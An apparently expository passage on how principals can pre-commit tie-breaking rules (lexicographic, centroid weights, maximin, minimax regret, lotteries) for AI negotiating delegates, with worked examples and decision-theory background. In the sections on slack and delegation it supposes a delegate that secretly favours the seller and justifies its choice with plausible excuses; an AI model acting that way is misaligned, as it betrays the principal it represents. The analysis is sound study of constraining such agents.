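# Pre-committed tie-breaking rules for AI negotiators choosing among undominated deals

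## Vague instructions and the deals they cannot rank

In delegated negotiation, a principal, which may be a person or a firm, sends a delegate to negotiate on its behalf with a counterpart. AI systems can now act as delegates. In the *Choose Your Agent* (2026) experiment, players of a bargaining game had access to AI advisors, coaches and delegates. The delegate chose and carried out each action by itself. The player could read its reasons but could not veto or change what it did.

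Business deals usually settle several issues at once, such as price, delivery date and warranty. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models bargain over business-school scenarios, represents a deal as a list of contract terms. Each side has a private utility function that scores every possible list, and a deal breaker scores minus infinity. Two sides that care about different issues can both gain by trading concessions, which they can't do when price is the only issue. But a delegate can judge such a trade only if it knows how much the principal would give up on delivery for a given improvement in price. The benchmark's scenarios include complete utility functions that specify this, but real principals seldom provide one.

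### Why principals give rankings and limits

Users give vague instructions partly because detailed ones take effort. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists writing about AI agents in digital markets, describe users as weighing decision quality against the effort they save. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models spent a week buying and selling belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. The models' instructions came from interviews that took less than ten minutes each and did not always produce much detail. The models then closed deals without checking back with anyone.

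A longer interview would not necessarily fix this. An exact instruction would need a weight for each issue, which is a number for how much it matters to move that issue from its worst level to its best. According to *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016), different methods of asking for weights lead to different answers, so "true" weights are more or less impossible to obtain. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) describe an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues. One programme cleans a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another cleans it partially for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in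 only 12% of cases. If a person's trade-off depends that much on how the question is asked, they have no exact weight to give a delegate.

In *Preference Programming*, a survey of methods for deciding with incomplete preferences, Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) add that people pushed to state their preferences more precisely than they feel confident doing may distrust the results. The methods they review accept looser statements, such as a ranking of issues by importance, a range for a weight, or a claim that one issue matters at least twice as much as another. Each of these narrows the set of possible weights but leaves more than one. A limit on the terms themselves, such as a maximum price, instead removes deals from the menu (the set of deals available to the delegate when it chooses) and doesn't help the delegate choose among the rest.

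### Preferences with more than one utility function

Classical utility theory assumes completeness, which means that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory without this assumption. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes Aumann's complaint that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning that even an ideally rational person might lack complete preferences.

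Aumann's theory still used one utility function. That function has to respect every preference the person does have, and it also puts a number on pairs about which the person has no view. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, replaced the single function with a set of them, U:

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if *p*'s expected score is at least as high as *q*'s under every function in U.

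Here *p* and *q* are lotteries over outcomes, and a definite deal is a lottery with one possible result. They proved that such a set exists whenever preferences satisfy two standard axioms, independence and continuity, and the space of outcomes is compact, a condition that any finite menu meets. McCarthy and colleagues later found more abstract settings in which a weaker form of continuity is not enough, but these have uncountably many dimensions, so the problem does not arise for a contract with three clauses.

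For a given negotiation, U is the set of all admissible utility functions, meaning those that score every deal and are consistent with everything the principal has said. One deal dominates another if it is at least as good under every function in U and better under some. A deal is undominated if no available deal dominates it. When functions in U rank two deals in opposite orders, the instructions leave that pair unranked.

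A delegate that needs to rank every pair of options can use a completion, a full ranking that agrees with the principal's vague preferences wherever they rank a pair. Aumann's single function produces one. Dubra and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the original preferences from this function. Maximising it also leads to an undominated option, while using the whole set U finds all of them. The principal's instructions specify only the whole set, so a delegate that chooses one completion adds rankings the principal did not give.

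### Five deals and one ranking

Suppose a buyer tells its delegate that price matters at least as much as delivery, and delivery at least as much as warranty. The buyer scores each issue from 0 for the worst level in play to 100 for the best, so a high price score means a cheap deal. Five deals are available, with scores for price, delivery and warranty in that order:

- A (90, 20, 10)
- B (70, 70, 30)
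- C (60, 60, 85)
- D (65, 62, 40)
- E (78, 42, 15)

We also assume that the buyer's overall score is a weighted sum of the three, the form that Salo and Hämäläinen use. This assumption would fail for a buyer to whom a low price is worthless if the goods arrive late.

Write the weights on price, delivery and warranty as *p*, *d* and *w*. They add up to 1, and the buyer's ranking says that *p* ≥ *d* ≥ *w* ≥ 0. Infinitely many weightings satisfy this, but all of them are mixtures of three:

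(*p*, *d*, *w*) = (*p* − *d*) × (1, 0, 0) + 2(*d* − *w*) × (1/2, 1/2, 0) + 3*w* × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

Because the criteria are ranked, none of the multipliers is negative, and they sum to *p* + *d* + *w*, which is 1. For example, the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are a mix of 20% price-only weights, 20% an even split between price and delivery, and 60% equal weights on all three criteria. *An elementary proof of Paelinck’s theorem* (1991) covers the general result for ranked criteria, and *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights* (Llamazares, 2024) gives a method for finding the corner points under other constraints too.

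A dominance check needs only three comparisons per pair of deals, one at each corner. Every admissible set of weights is a mixture of the three corners, and the gap between two deals' scores under those weights is the same mixture of their gaps at the corners. So if B scores at least as high as D at all three corners, it does so under all admissible weights.

| Deal | Price only (1, 0, 0) | Price and delivery equal (1/2, 1/2, 0) | All equal (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
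|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 55 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 56.7 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 68.3 |
| D | 65 | 63.5 | 55.7 |
| E | 78 | 60 | 45 |

B scores higher than D in every column, so B dominates D and the delegate should not sign D. An issue-by-issue comparison would have missed this, because D has the better warranty, 40 against 30. But under the buyer's ranking, warranty weighs no more than price or delivery, so D's 10-point lead on warranty cannot make up for B's leads of 5 on price and 8 on delivery.

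The remaining deals, A, B, C and E, are all undominated. A scores highest on price alone, B when price and delivery count equally, and C when all three do. E scores higher than B and C on price alone, and higher than A in the other two columns, so none of the three dominates it.

Adding the three columns of corner scores also gives a completion, meaning a full ranking that never contradicts the buyer. Price-only weights don't quite give one, because they treat two equally cheap deals as equal even when one arrives sooner. Completions need more care in infinite settings, and Aumann (1964) had to correct one of the 1962 theorems. That theorem holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as three do here.

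### The odd position of deal E

E is undominated, but no admissible weights make it the best deal. A fair coin toss between A and B gives average scores of (80, 45, 20), higher than E's on all three issues. The average of A and B therefore scores above E under every weighting, so at least one of the two must score above E. Which one does depends on the weights, so neither A nor B dominates E by itself.

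"Undominated" and "best for some admissible utility function" are therefore different tests. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* treats them separately, as dominance and potential optimality. Cailloux and Destercke describe the same distinction for uncertain probabilities, using the terms maximality and E-admissibility (unrelated to deal E). *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) includes a picture of the two-criterion case, with an undominated point in a dent in the frontier of available options.

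If the buyer has definite weights that it hasn't stated, signing E is certainly a mistake, even though nobody can say whether it should have signed A or B. But Salo and Hämäläinen note that the stricter test throws out options that do reasonably well across the whole range of weights. E's lowest score in the table is 45 and A's is 40, so a cautious buyer might prefer E to A. The weaker test is also the natural one for judging whether a delegate broke its instructions. A delegate that signed E can always reply that no single deal on the table was better under every reading of those instructions. It can even produce a completion with E at the top, as long as it isn't required to build that ranking from weights.

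### Slack

Slack is the delegate's freedom to choose among undominated deals without contradicting its instructions. In the example, the delegate could justify choosing any of four deals. A has the best price, and the buyer put price first. B has the highest combined score on the two issues the buyer ranked above warranty. C has the highest total. E is cheaper than B and C, and has better delivery and a better warranty than A.

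Suppose the delegate favours the seller, perhaps because the seller's company built it. If honouring warranties costs the seller most, the delegate signs A. If the seller mainly wants to hold its price, the delegate signs C. Neither choice breaks the buyer's instructions, but a buyer who cares about all three issues equally gets 40 points from A and could have had 68.3 from C, while a buyer who cares only about price gets 60 from C and could have had 90.

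The four deals are unranked rather than tied, though "tie-breaking rule" is a convenient name for the remedy. If B and C were tied, any small improvement to B would make B the better deal. But if B improves by one point on every issue, to (71, 71, 31), it is still unranked against C, because it remains ahead on price and behind on the total. "Tied" also suggests that the choice doesn't matter, when it can make a difference of 30 points.

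Cailloux and Destercke distinguish two reasons a pair of deals may be unranked. The principal may have a full ranking that nobody has yet learned, or there may be no ranking to learn. More questions would help only in the first case. If a buyer finds speed and warranty cover impossible to compare, more questions would not produce a ranking, but the delegate must still sign a deal.

For the same reason, a surprising deal is poor evidence of disloyalty. A loyal delegate facing A, B, C and E also has to go beyond its instructions, and it will sometimes guess wrong. One participant in Anthropic's marketplace ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Nothing suggests that the model was working for the seller; it had very little information about its principal and guessed. A careless delegate that takes the first acceptable offer can sign the same deal too, so the contract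 doesn't show whether the delegate was loyal, disloyal or careless. The remedies differ, though, because better information about the principal improves a loyal delegate's guess but could help a disloyal one find a better excuse.

### Fixing the choice in advance

The principal can remove the delegate's choice by setting a tie-breaking rule before the negotiation, a procedure that picks one deal from the undominated ones. The rule might use a priority order among the issues, a set of standard weights, or the deal with the best worst case. These rules do not all select the same deal from the buyer's menu, which is the reason to settle on one early. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that when a group decides with incomplete preferences, opportunistic members may insist on whichever rule supports the option they already favour, and they recommend agreeing beforehand on principles for using such rules.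 A delegate left to choose its own rule after seeing the menu could do the same.

How much a fixed rule helps the buyer depends on three things. The first is how much of the delegate's discretion it removes, given that the delegate also influences which deals reach the menu. The second is how much worse off it leaves a buyer whose real but unknown preferences favored a different deal. The third is whether anyone can check, after the contract is signed, that the delegate applied the rule.

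## The rules a principal can fix in advance

A rule that accepts any choice supported by some reading of the instructions fails on the buyer's five deals. D beats C if only price counts, 65 to 60. C beats B if all three issues count equally, 68.3 to 56.7. A delegate holding B could therefore swap it for C, and C for D, with a good reason each time, and finish with a deal that B dominates. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) discusses similar preferences for people who are unsure about probabilities, who rate one option at least as good as another if at least one plausible probability distribution supports it. These "justifiable" preferences can rank any two options, but they aren't transitive, so a chain of acceptable swaps can end with an unacceptable option.

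A tie-breaking rule avoids this by ranking all the deals on the menu in one order, or by drawing lots. The table applies five rules to the buyer's menu.

| Rule, and what it compares | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, price first (price score) | 90 | 70 | 60 | 65 | 78 | A |
| Rank-order centroid weights (weighted score) | 61.7 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | B |
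| Maximin (lowest score over admissible weights) | 40 | 56.7 | 60 | 55.7 | 45 | C |
| Minimax regret (largest shortfall, lower is better) | 28.3 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 23.3 | B |
| Lottery over undominated deals (chance) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | one at random |

The lexicographic rule, centroid weights and maximin pick three different deals, and all three fit what the buyer said about price, delivery and warranty.

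### A strict order of priorities

The lexicographic rule keeps the deals with the best score on the top-priority issue. If several remain, it keeps those with the best score on the next issue, and so on down the list. With price first, it picks A because no other deal reaches 90, so delivery and warranty don't affect the choice.

The rule needs no weights or scores, only an order of issues and, within each issue, an order from worse to better. The drawback is that a tiny difference on one issue can decide the choice. If the seller also offered (90.1, 0, 0), the rule would pick it over A, giving up all of A's delivery and warranty points for a tenth of a point on price.

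A designer can soften a strict price-first rule by using fixed price bands and treating every price in a band as equal, although two nearly identical prices can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. A tolerance between pairs of deals, such as "ignore price differences under two points", is riskier because it can produce a cycle in which every deal loses to another. For example, if three deals have price and delivery scores of (73, 10), (71.5, 20) and (70, 30), the second beats the first on delivery, the third beats the second on delivery, and the first beats the third on price.

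It matters whether the buyer or the delegate's designer supplied the strict priority order. The buyer said that price matters at least as much as delivery, which is consistent with weights of 0.4 on price and 0.35 on delivery. A lexicographic order is a much stronger claim, because it means that no improvement in delivery or warranty, however large, makes up for any loss on price. If the buyer holds that view and says so when asked, then the buyer has ranked every pair of deals, A is the only undominated one, and no tie-breaking rule is needed. If the buyer gave only a ranking and the designer turned it into a strict order, the designer chose A. Both cases produce the same contract. Asking whether the buyer would move from A to B, giving up 20 points on price to gain 50 on delivery and 20 on warranty, would distinguish the two cases. A buyer who answers yes has rejected the strict order.

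A designer's default can also contradict the buyer's ranking. Suppose the default puts warranty first and C is not on offer. The rule then picks D, with 40 for warranty, although B dominates D for this buyer. This can't happen when the strict order agrees with the buyer's ranking, because a deal that dominated the winner would have to match it on price, then on delivery, then on warranty, and so couldn't be better on any of them.

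### Standard weights

Rank-order centroid weights are the average of all the weightings consistent with a ranking. For *n* ranked issues, the issue in position *k* gets

*w*ₖ = (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

With three issues, this gives weights of 11/18 for price, 5/18 for delivery and 2/18 for warranty, or about 61%, 28% and 11%. B scores highest, with 65.6 points, and E lowest, with 61.0, a narrow spread for five such different contracts.

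The centroid score would be the buyer's expected score from the deal if every admissible weighting were equally likely to be the buyer's. That makes the rule a form of Bayesian choice, in which the chooser assigns probabilities to whatever is unknown and picks the option with the best average result. Guggenberger and Huang (2025) study choices between treatments in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*. They object that the Bayesian approach is subjective and can perform poorly when the assumed probabilities are wrong. The same objection applies here, since a ranking is no evidence that real buyers' weights are spread evenly.

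The even spread also depends on how the designer divides the contract into issues. Suppose the designer splits warranty into length of cover and scope of cover, ranks them third and fourth, and gives each the old warranty score. The four centroid weights are now about 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%. Warranty's total weight rises from 11% to 21%, and the rule switches from B to C, which now scores 65.2 points to B's 61.7, even though the buyer's wishes haven't changed. The lexicographic rule, maximin and minimax regret keep their choices after this split.

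Centroid weights always pick an undominated deal. They give some weight to every corner of the admissible set, so a deal that dominates another must also have a higher centroid score. The centroid is also an admissible weighting, so the rule never picks a deal like E, which isn't the best under any admissible weights.

### The best worst case

Maximin picks the deal whose lowest score across the admissible weightings is highest. As with dominance, checking the three corner scores is enough. C's lowest score is 60, so it is worth at least 60 points to the buyer under any weights that fit the ranking. This guarantee does not limit how much higher another deal might have scored under the buyer's real weights.

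The rule works with any limits on the weights, and more specific instructions can change its choice. Suppose the buyer adds that price carries at least half the total weight. The corner (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) then replaces the all-equal corner. B scores 60 there and at least 70 at the other two corners, so its floor is now 60, the same as C's.

Maximin ranks B and C equally in that case. Leximin extends it by comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. B's corner scores from lowest to highest are 60, 70 and 70, while C's are 60, 60 and 66.3, so leximin picks B. The result depends on which weightings are on the list, so a principal who uses leximin should fix that list along with the rule.

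Plain maximin can even tie a deal with one that dominates it. If the original menu also includes (60, 60, 80), a copy of C with a slightly worse warranty, that deal's floor is also 60, because the floor occurs where warranty has no weight. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) uses a consistency condition that permits such ties, since two options may be equal in the final ranking even when the original preference strictly ranks one above the other. A principal has less reason to permit them, because a delegate free to break the tie as it likes can sign the worse deal. Either leximin over the corners or breaking the tie by centroid score solves the problem.

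Maximin over issues sounds similar, but it picks the deal whose lowest score on any single issue is highest. On the full menu it also picks C. Without C, it picks D, whose lowest score is 40, over B, whose lowest is 30, even though D is dominated. This happens because the procedure ignores the buyer's ranking of the issues. It would be right for a buyer who had said nothing about importance, since all the weight might then lie on any one issue.

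The other procedure treats the two parties equally by maximizing the smaller of their gains. That requires the seller's utility function and a way to compare it with the buyer's. Maximin over admissible weights uses neither, so C's floor of 60 doesn't show whether the deal is fair to the seller. A designer who writes "best worst case" into a delegate's instructions should specify whether it means the worst case over the admissible weights or the smaller of the two parties' gains.

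### The smallest regret

Minimax regret compares each deal with the best one the buyer could have had. For every admissible weighting, the delegate subtracts the deal's score from that of the best available deal. The largest difference is the deal's maximum regret, and the rule picks the deal with the smallest maximum regret. As before, the delegate only needs to check the corners. A's maximum regret is 28.3, when all issues count equally and C would have been best. C's is 30, when only price counts. B is never more than 20 points behind the best deal, so the rule picks B.

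Guggenberger and Huang prefer minimax regret to maximin partly because maximin is often uninformative, meaning that every available policy has the same worst case. For a buyer, that would happen if every deal scored zero under some admissible weighting. But minimax regret can also produce ties, so it too needs a further tie-break. For example, a copy of B with one point less warranty, (70, 70, 29), has the same maximum regret as B, 20, although B dominates it.

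Most of Guggenberger and Huang's paper is about the amount of computation needed. In one of their problems, with 300 observations on each of two treatments, there are about 10¹³⁶³⁶ candidate rules, and their algorithm took 51 minutes to get very close to the known optimum. The buyer's problem takes only 15 subtractions. Regret is demanding for a delegate because the delegate needs to know the whole menu, since a missing deal can change every other deal's regret.

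Without C on the buyer's menu, the best available scores at the three corners are 90, 70 and 56.7. E falls short of these by 12, 10 and 11.7 points, so its maximum regret is 12. The rule picks E because the maximum regret is higher for A (16.7) and B (20). With C on the menu, the rule picks B, so adding C changes the choice even though the rule doesn't pick C.

Mathematicians have compared choice criteria by such properties since Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describes the relevant property, row adjunction, which requires that adding an option either leave the choice unchanged or switch it to the new option. Minimax regret violates this property. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses failures of a closely related condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, to identify how much ambiguity a decision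 maker perceives.

The violation isn't plainly irrational, since adding C shows that a buyer who cares about warranty has more to lose by signing E than the smaller menu suggested. But it is a weakness for a principal worried about steering, because anyone who can add a deal to the menu can influence the choice without wanting that deal signed.

The lexicographic rule, centroid weights and maximin don't have this problem as long as the scores stay fixed and the rule also settles exact ties. Each ranks all possible deals in a single order and picks the highest-ranked deal on the menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, describe choice by a single ordering as the first explanation an observer would look for. A single ordering also lets a delegate score each offer as it arrives, without a list of the others.

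### Drawing lots

A lottery removes the delegate's discretion without requiring any assumption about what the buyer wants, so it is a useful baseline for judging the other rules. The delegate discards D, which B dominates, and picks one of A, B, C and E at random with equal probability. The random numbers must come from a source that the delegate can't influence or draw from again.

The four deals have an average centroid score of 62.75. B is clearly above that at 65.6, C is about level with it, and A is below it at 61.7. So if every admissible weighting is equally likely, a buyer on this menu does slightly worse with a strict price-first rule, which picks A, than with a lottery. Finding out how often this happens would require simulation, because this is only one invented menu.

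The buyer would do better than with an equal-chance lottery by splitting E's 25% evenly between A and B, because a coin toss between those two beats E under every weighting. The delegate could also draw a set of admissible weights at random and sign the deal that scores highest under them. If all admissible weightings are equally likely, this method selects A 30.9% of the time, B 40.6% and C 28.5%, and never selects E.

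Drawing weights also limits how much a seller can gain by offering near copies of a deal. If the seller offers nine variants of A, each trading a little on price for a little on delivery, then 10 of the 13 undominated deals are versions of A, and an equal lottery picks one of them 77% of the time. With drawn weights, the chance of picking a version of A hardly changes, because the range of weights that favours one hardly changes.

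### How the scores affect the choice

A principal who fixes the rule should also fix what 0 and 100 stand for on each issue. If these endpoints come from the current offers, a new offer can change every score, which can reverse a choice made by centroid weights or maximin too.

Rules also differ in what the principal must supply and in which changes to a scale can affect them. Shifting a scale means adding the same number of points to every deal's score on one issue, and stretching it means multiplying those scores by a constant.

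| Rule | What it needs | Can a shift change the choice? | Can a stretch change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | A strict order of issues | No | No |
| Centroid weights | A ranking of issues and numerical scores | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Limits on the weights and numerical scores | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Limits on the weights, numerical scores and the full menu | No | Yes |
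| Lottery | Limits on the weights, numerical scores and a trusted random draw | No | Yes, by changing which deals are undominated |

Suppose the designer sets the top of the warranty scale at a level of cover that nobody offers, so that every warranty score halves. If the buyer's ranking stays the same, maximin still picks C and centroid weights still pick B, but minimax regret switches to E, whose largest shortfall is now 12. Halving the price scores instead would make centroid weights favour C over B by about 0.3 of a point. The buyer should reconsider the ranking after any such change, because it changes the step from 0 to 100 that the issue's weight refers to, but a buyer who has filled in a short form may never learn that the scale moved.

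A shift affects only maximin. If a new law adds 15 points of warranty cover to every deal, the differences between the deals don't change. But B's floor rises from 56.7 to 61.7, while C's stays at 60 because warranty has no weight in C's worst case, so maximin switches from C to B. TU Delft lists this as a violation of bonus invariance, the principle that a bonus received whatever one chooses shouldn't affect the choice. A cautious buyer could answer that if the law already takes care of warranty, there is less reason to give up price and delivery for it.

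### The axioms behind caution

The usual argument for a standard rule is convenience, but maximin also has a formal argument in its favor. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) considers someone who has to decide even though their well-founded preferences are incomplete. It calls a choice "objectively" rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and "subjectively" rational if others can't convince the person that it is wrong. For a delegate, the objective standard corresponds to what it can prove from its instructions, and the subjective standard to a complete ranking of the deals that nobody can show to be wrong.

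Their decision maker has a set of probability distributions over possible states of the world. The mathematics carries over to the buyer if issues take the place of states, and weights the place of probabilities. An option with the same result in every state then becomes a balanced deal, such as (60, 60, 60), which scores 60 under every weighting. Two conditions connect the incomplete preference to the full ranking:

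- Consistency: if every admissible weighting scores one deal at least as high as another, the full ranking does too.
- Default to Certainty: if any admissible weighting scores a deal below a balanced deal, the full ranking puts the balanced deal strictly above it.

Together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, these conditions leave only maximin. Take B, whose lowest score is 56.7. By continuity, the full ranking must place B level with some balanced deal. That deal can't be (58, 58, 58), because equal weights score B below 58, so Default to Certainty puts the balanced deal strictly above B. It can't be (55, 55, 55) either, because every weighting scores B above 56, so Consistency puts B at least level with (56, 56, 56), which is better than (55, 55, 55). The same reasoning rules out every value except B's floor of 56.7. The argument applies to every deal, so the full ranking orders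 deals by their floors.

Gilboa and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker condition, Caution, which requires only that the balanced deal be at least as good. That version needs extra assumptions about the full ranking.

In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) apply the same idea to tastes. Their decision maker knows the probabilities but is unsure which utility function in a set to use for money, and so values each lottery at the lowest sure sum it is worth under any of them. Someone who thinks an even chance of $10,000 or nothing might be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 will pay at most $3,500 for it. They prove that an incomplete preference over lotteries that meets standard conditions has exactly one cautious completion. A completion is cautious if it takes the sure sum whenever the original preference does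 not rank the lottery at least as high.

There is evidence that people favour certainty in this way. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 80% of 95 subjects chose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. A second problem divided both probabilities by four, so subjects chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. More than half of the subjects chose the sure 3,000 in the first problem and the chance of 4,000 in the second, which expected utility theory can't explain. But these gambles had known odds, so the experiment doesn't show that people want a delegate to treat their unstated priorities as a danger.

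### Reasons to reject the axioms

Consistency is hard to dispute, but Default to Certainty is a much stronger assumption. It requires the buyer to prefer the balanced deal (58, 58, 58) to B, even though B is 1.3 points worse under equal weights and 12 points better under price-only weights or an even split between price and delivery. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that critics often call worst-case evaluation unreasonable. They explain that without this cautious condition, the worst case may cover only some of the admissible weightings. If the full ranking also satisfies the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory, it uses just one weighting. Ranking deals by centroid weights fits this description, although the axioms give no reason to choose the centroid over any other admissible weighting.

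The opposite of caution has equally tidy axioms. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) starts from a stricter test of confident preference, in which one option's worst case must beat the other's best case. Adding caution to that test leads to maximin. Adding a mirror-image condition called "abandon" leads to maximax, which takes the deal with the highest best case, and for the buyer that is A. The other completions the paper allows score each option somewhere between its worst and best cases. If the best case has the same share of the score for every deal, the buyer's choice is C when that share is below about 0.48 and A when it is above. No such share selects B, which both centroid weights and minimax regret select.

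Echenique and colleagues also note that lexicographic completions can fail the continuity condition behind this result. Gilboa and colleagues' theorem assumes continuity too, so it excludes a strict price-first order. A buyer who would accept any delivery date for a slightly lower price has no reason to assume continuity.

*The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) shows that each preference in a general class of maximin preferences is the least cautious ranking that is at least as cautious as every preference in the set it came from. This is a good argument for maximin if a buyer wants to satisfy its most cautious possible self, but it doesn't explain why the buyer should choose by that self's preferences.

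A harder problem is defining "certainty" for a contract. In the original theory, the safe option is a known outcome. A balanced deal such as (60, 60, 60) is safe only because of how somebody drew the scales, and stretching the warranty scale makes it unbalanced. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make a related point about an earlier model by the economist Fabio Maccheroni, which takes the lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions. In that model, even a sure outcome has several values, one for each function. Cerreia-Vioglio's group avoids this by converting everything to money first.

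The same cautious reasoning gives the buyer a different answer if the safe options are contracts with a given price and the worst delivery and warranty, such as (80, 0, 0). Under every admissible weighting, A is at least as good as (90, 0, 0), while B is only guaranteed to match (70, 0, 0), C (60, 0, 0) and E (78, 0, 0). The cautious choice is therefore A, whereas it was C when the safe options were balanced deals. Both choices follow from "when in doubt, take the safe option", so a principal who wants a cautious delegate has to say what counts as safe.

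Randomising causes a problem for maximin too. A coin toss between B and C has average corner scores of 65, 65 and 62.5, so its floor is 62.5, compared with 60 for C. The best lottery picks B with probability 5/13 and has a floor of 63.8. But the buyer signs only one contract, and if the coin lands on B, a delegate that applies maximin again would switch to C. The rule therefore has to specify whether the delegate may randomise and, if so, that the draw is final.

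Information that arrives in stages causes a similar reversal. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) imagine experts who know that climate sensitivity has a one-third probability of being low, but not how the other two thirds divides between medium and high. Suppose one policy works if sensitivity is low or high, and another works if it is medium or high. The worst-case chance of success is one third for the first policy and two thirds for the second, so maximin picks the second. If the experts then learn that sensitivity is not high, the worst-case chance stays at one third for the first policy but falls to zero for the second, so maximin switches to the first. If they learn that it is high, both policies work. The experts therefore start with the second policy even though they would not prefer it after either piece of news,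 and would want to abandon it after one.

Bastianello and colleagues restore consistency by adding probability distributions to the set, which leaves more options unranked. They mention that relying on a single expert would also work, but see no objective way to choose the best one. A designer who picks centroid weights has the same problem and settles it by convention. If the principal prefers maximin, the delegate can apply it once, to the final menu, with a separate instruction on when to stop negotiating.

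## When a fixed rule serves the principal better than the delegate's judgement

A tie-breaking rule makes no use of what the delegate has learned beyond its instructions and the menu. Suppose the buyer's old emails show that its last two machines broke down within a year. A loyal delegate that has read them would lean towards C, the deal with the long warranty, while a price-first rule would still select A. But a disloyal delegate could use the same emails as an excuse for a deal that suits the seller. Economists call this trade-off the delegation problem and usually study it with a manager or a public agency as the delegate.

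### Permitted actions and private information

The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the delegation problem in 1977 and developed it in a 1984 paper. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, summarises the set-up. Only the delegate observes the state of the world, θ. The principal announces a set of permitted actions, and the delegate then picks one, *a*. The result is worth *v*(*a*, θ) to the principal and *u*(*a*, θ) to the delegate. The principal cannot pay the delegate for choosing well, so the permitted set is its only means of control. The set can range from a single action, which leaves the delegate no discretion, to every possible action.

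In the buyer's case, the state is whatever the delegate knows about the buyer's real priorities beyond what the instructions say. A tie-breaking rule works like a set with one permitted action, because the deal it picks depends only on the menu, not on what the delegate knows.

### A worked case with one issue

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out the standard example from Holmström's 1984 paper. To make it concrete, suppose the action *a* is the length of a warranty, from 0 (none) to 1 (five years). The state θ is the length the buyer needs, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The buyer's loss is the squared distance (*a* − θ)². The delegate knows θ but favours θ + *b*, perhaps because its maker earns commission on warranties. If the bias *b* is 0.2, the delegate favours a warranty one year longer than the buyer needs.

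If the buyer fixes the length in advance, the best choice is the middle, two and a half years, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, 1/12. If the delegate has full discretion, it always overshoots by *b*, so the loss is *b*².

The buyer can also set a cap *c*. The delegate then takes θ + *b* if that is below the cap, and *c* otherwise. The best cap equals the average state among those where it binds. It binds when θ is above *c* − *b*, and the average of those states is (1 + *c* − *b*)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives *c* = 1 − *b*. The cap therefore binds in the top 2*b* of states, where the error runs evenly from −*b* to *b* and its average square is *b*²/3. In the other states the loss is still *b*², so the total is

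(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

| Bias *b* | Fixed length | Full discretion | Cap at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A fixed length is better than full discretion only when the bias *b* exceeds √(1/12), about 0.29, which is 17 months of unwanted warranty. The cap is better than both for any bias between 0 and 1/2. At 1/2, the cap is two and a half years and gives the same result as the fixed length, which remains the best choice for any larger bias.

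The buyer needs to know *b* to set the right cap, so a completely fixed rule can still be better for a moderately biased delegate, even though these figures make it look too strict. If the buyer expects a bias of 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but the bias is really 0.4, the expected loss is 0.102, which is higher than with the fixed length.

Anesi and Seidmann change one assumption, replacing the continuous range of states with a finite number of equally likely, evenly spaced ones. The best permitted set then usually has gaps, because a biased delegate would use the actions in between as a compromise. In an example with two states, the buyer needs either no warranty or a five-year one. A delegate with a bias of 0.2 and full discretion would buy one year for a buyer who needs none. If the buyer permits only zero or five years, the delegate picks zero in that case, because zero is closer than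 five to the one year it favours. The buyer then loses nothing in either state.

The same approach works on the continuous range if the delegate knows less. Suppose the delegate learns only whether the buyer needs more or less than two and a half years, and may choose only 15 or 45 months. With a bias of 0.2, it picks the right term each time, and the expected loss is 1/48, or 0.021, compared with 0.029 for a fully informed delegate under the best cap. Anesi and Seidmann prove that for every intermediate bias, some less informed delegate serves the principal better than a fully informed one. A buyer who doubts its delegate might therefore benefit from withholding the old emails.

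### When nobody knows which states are likely

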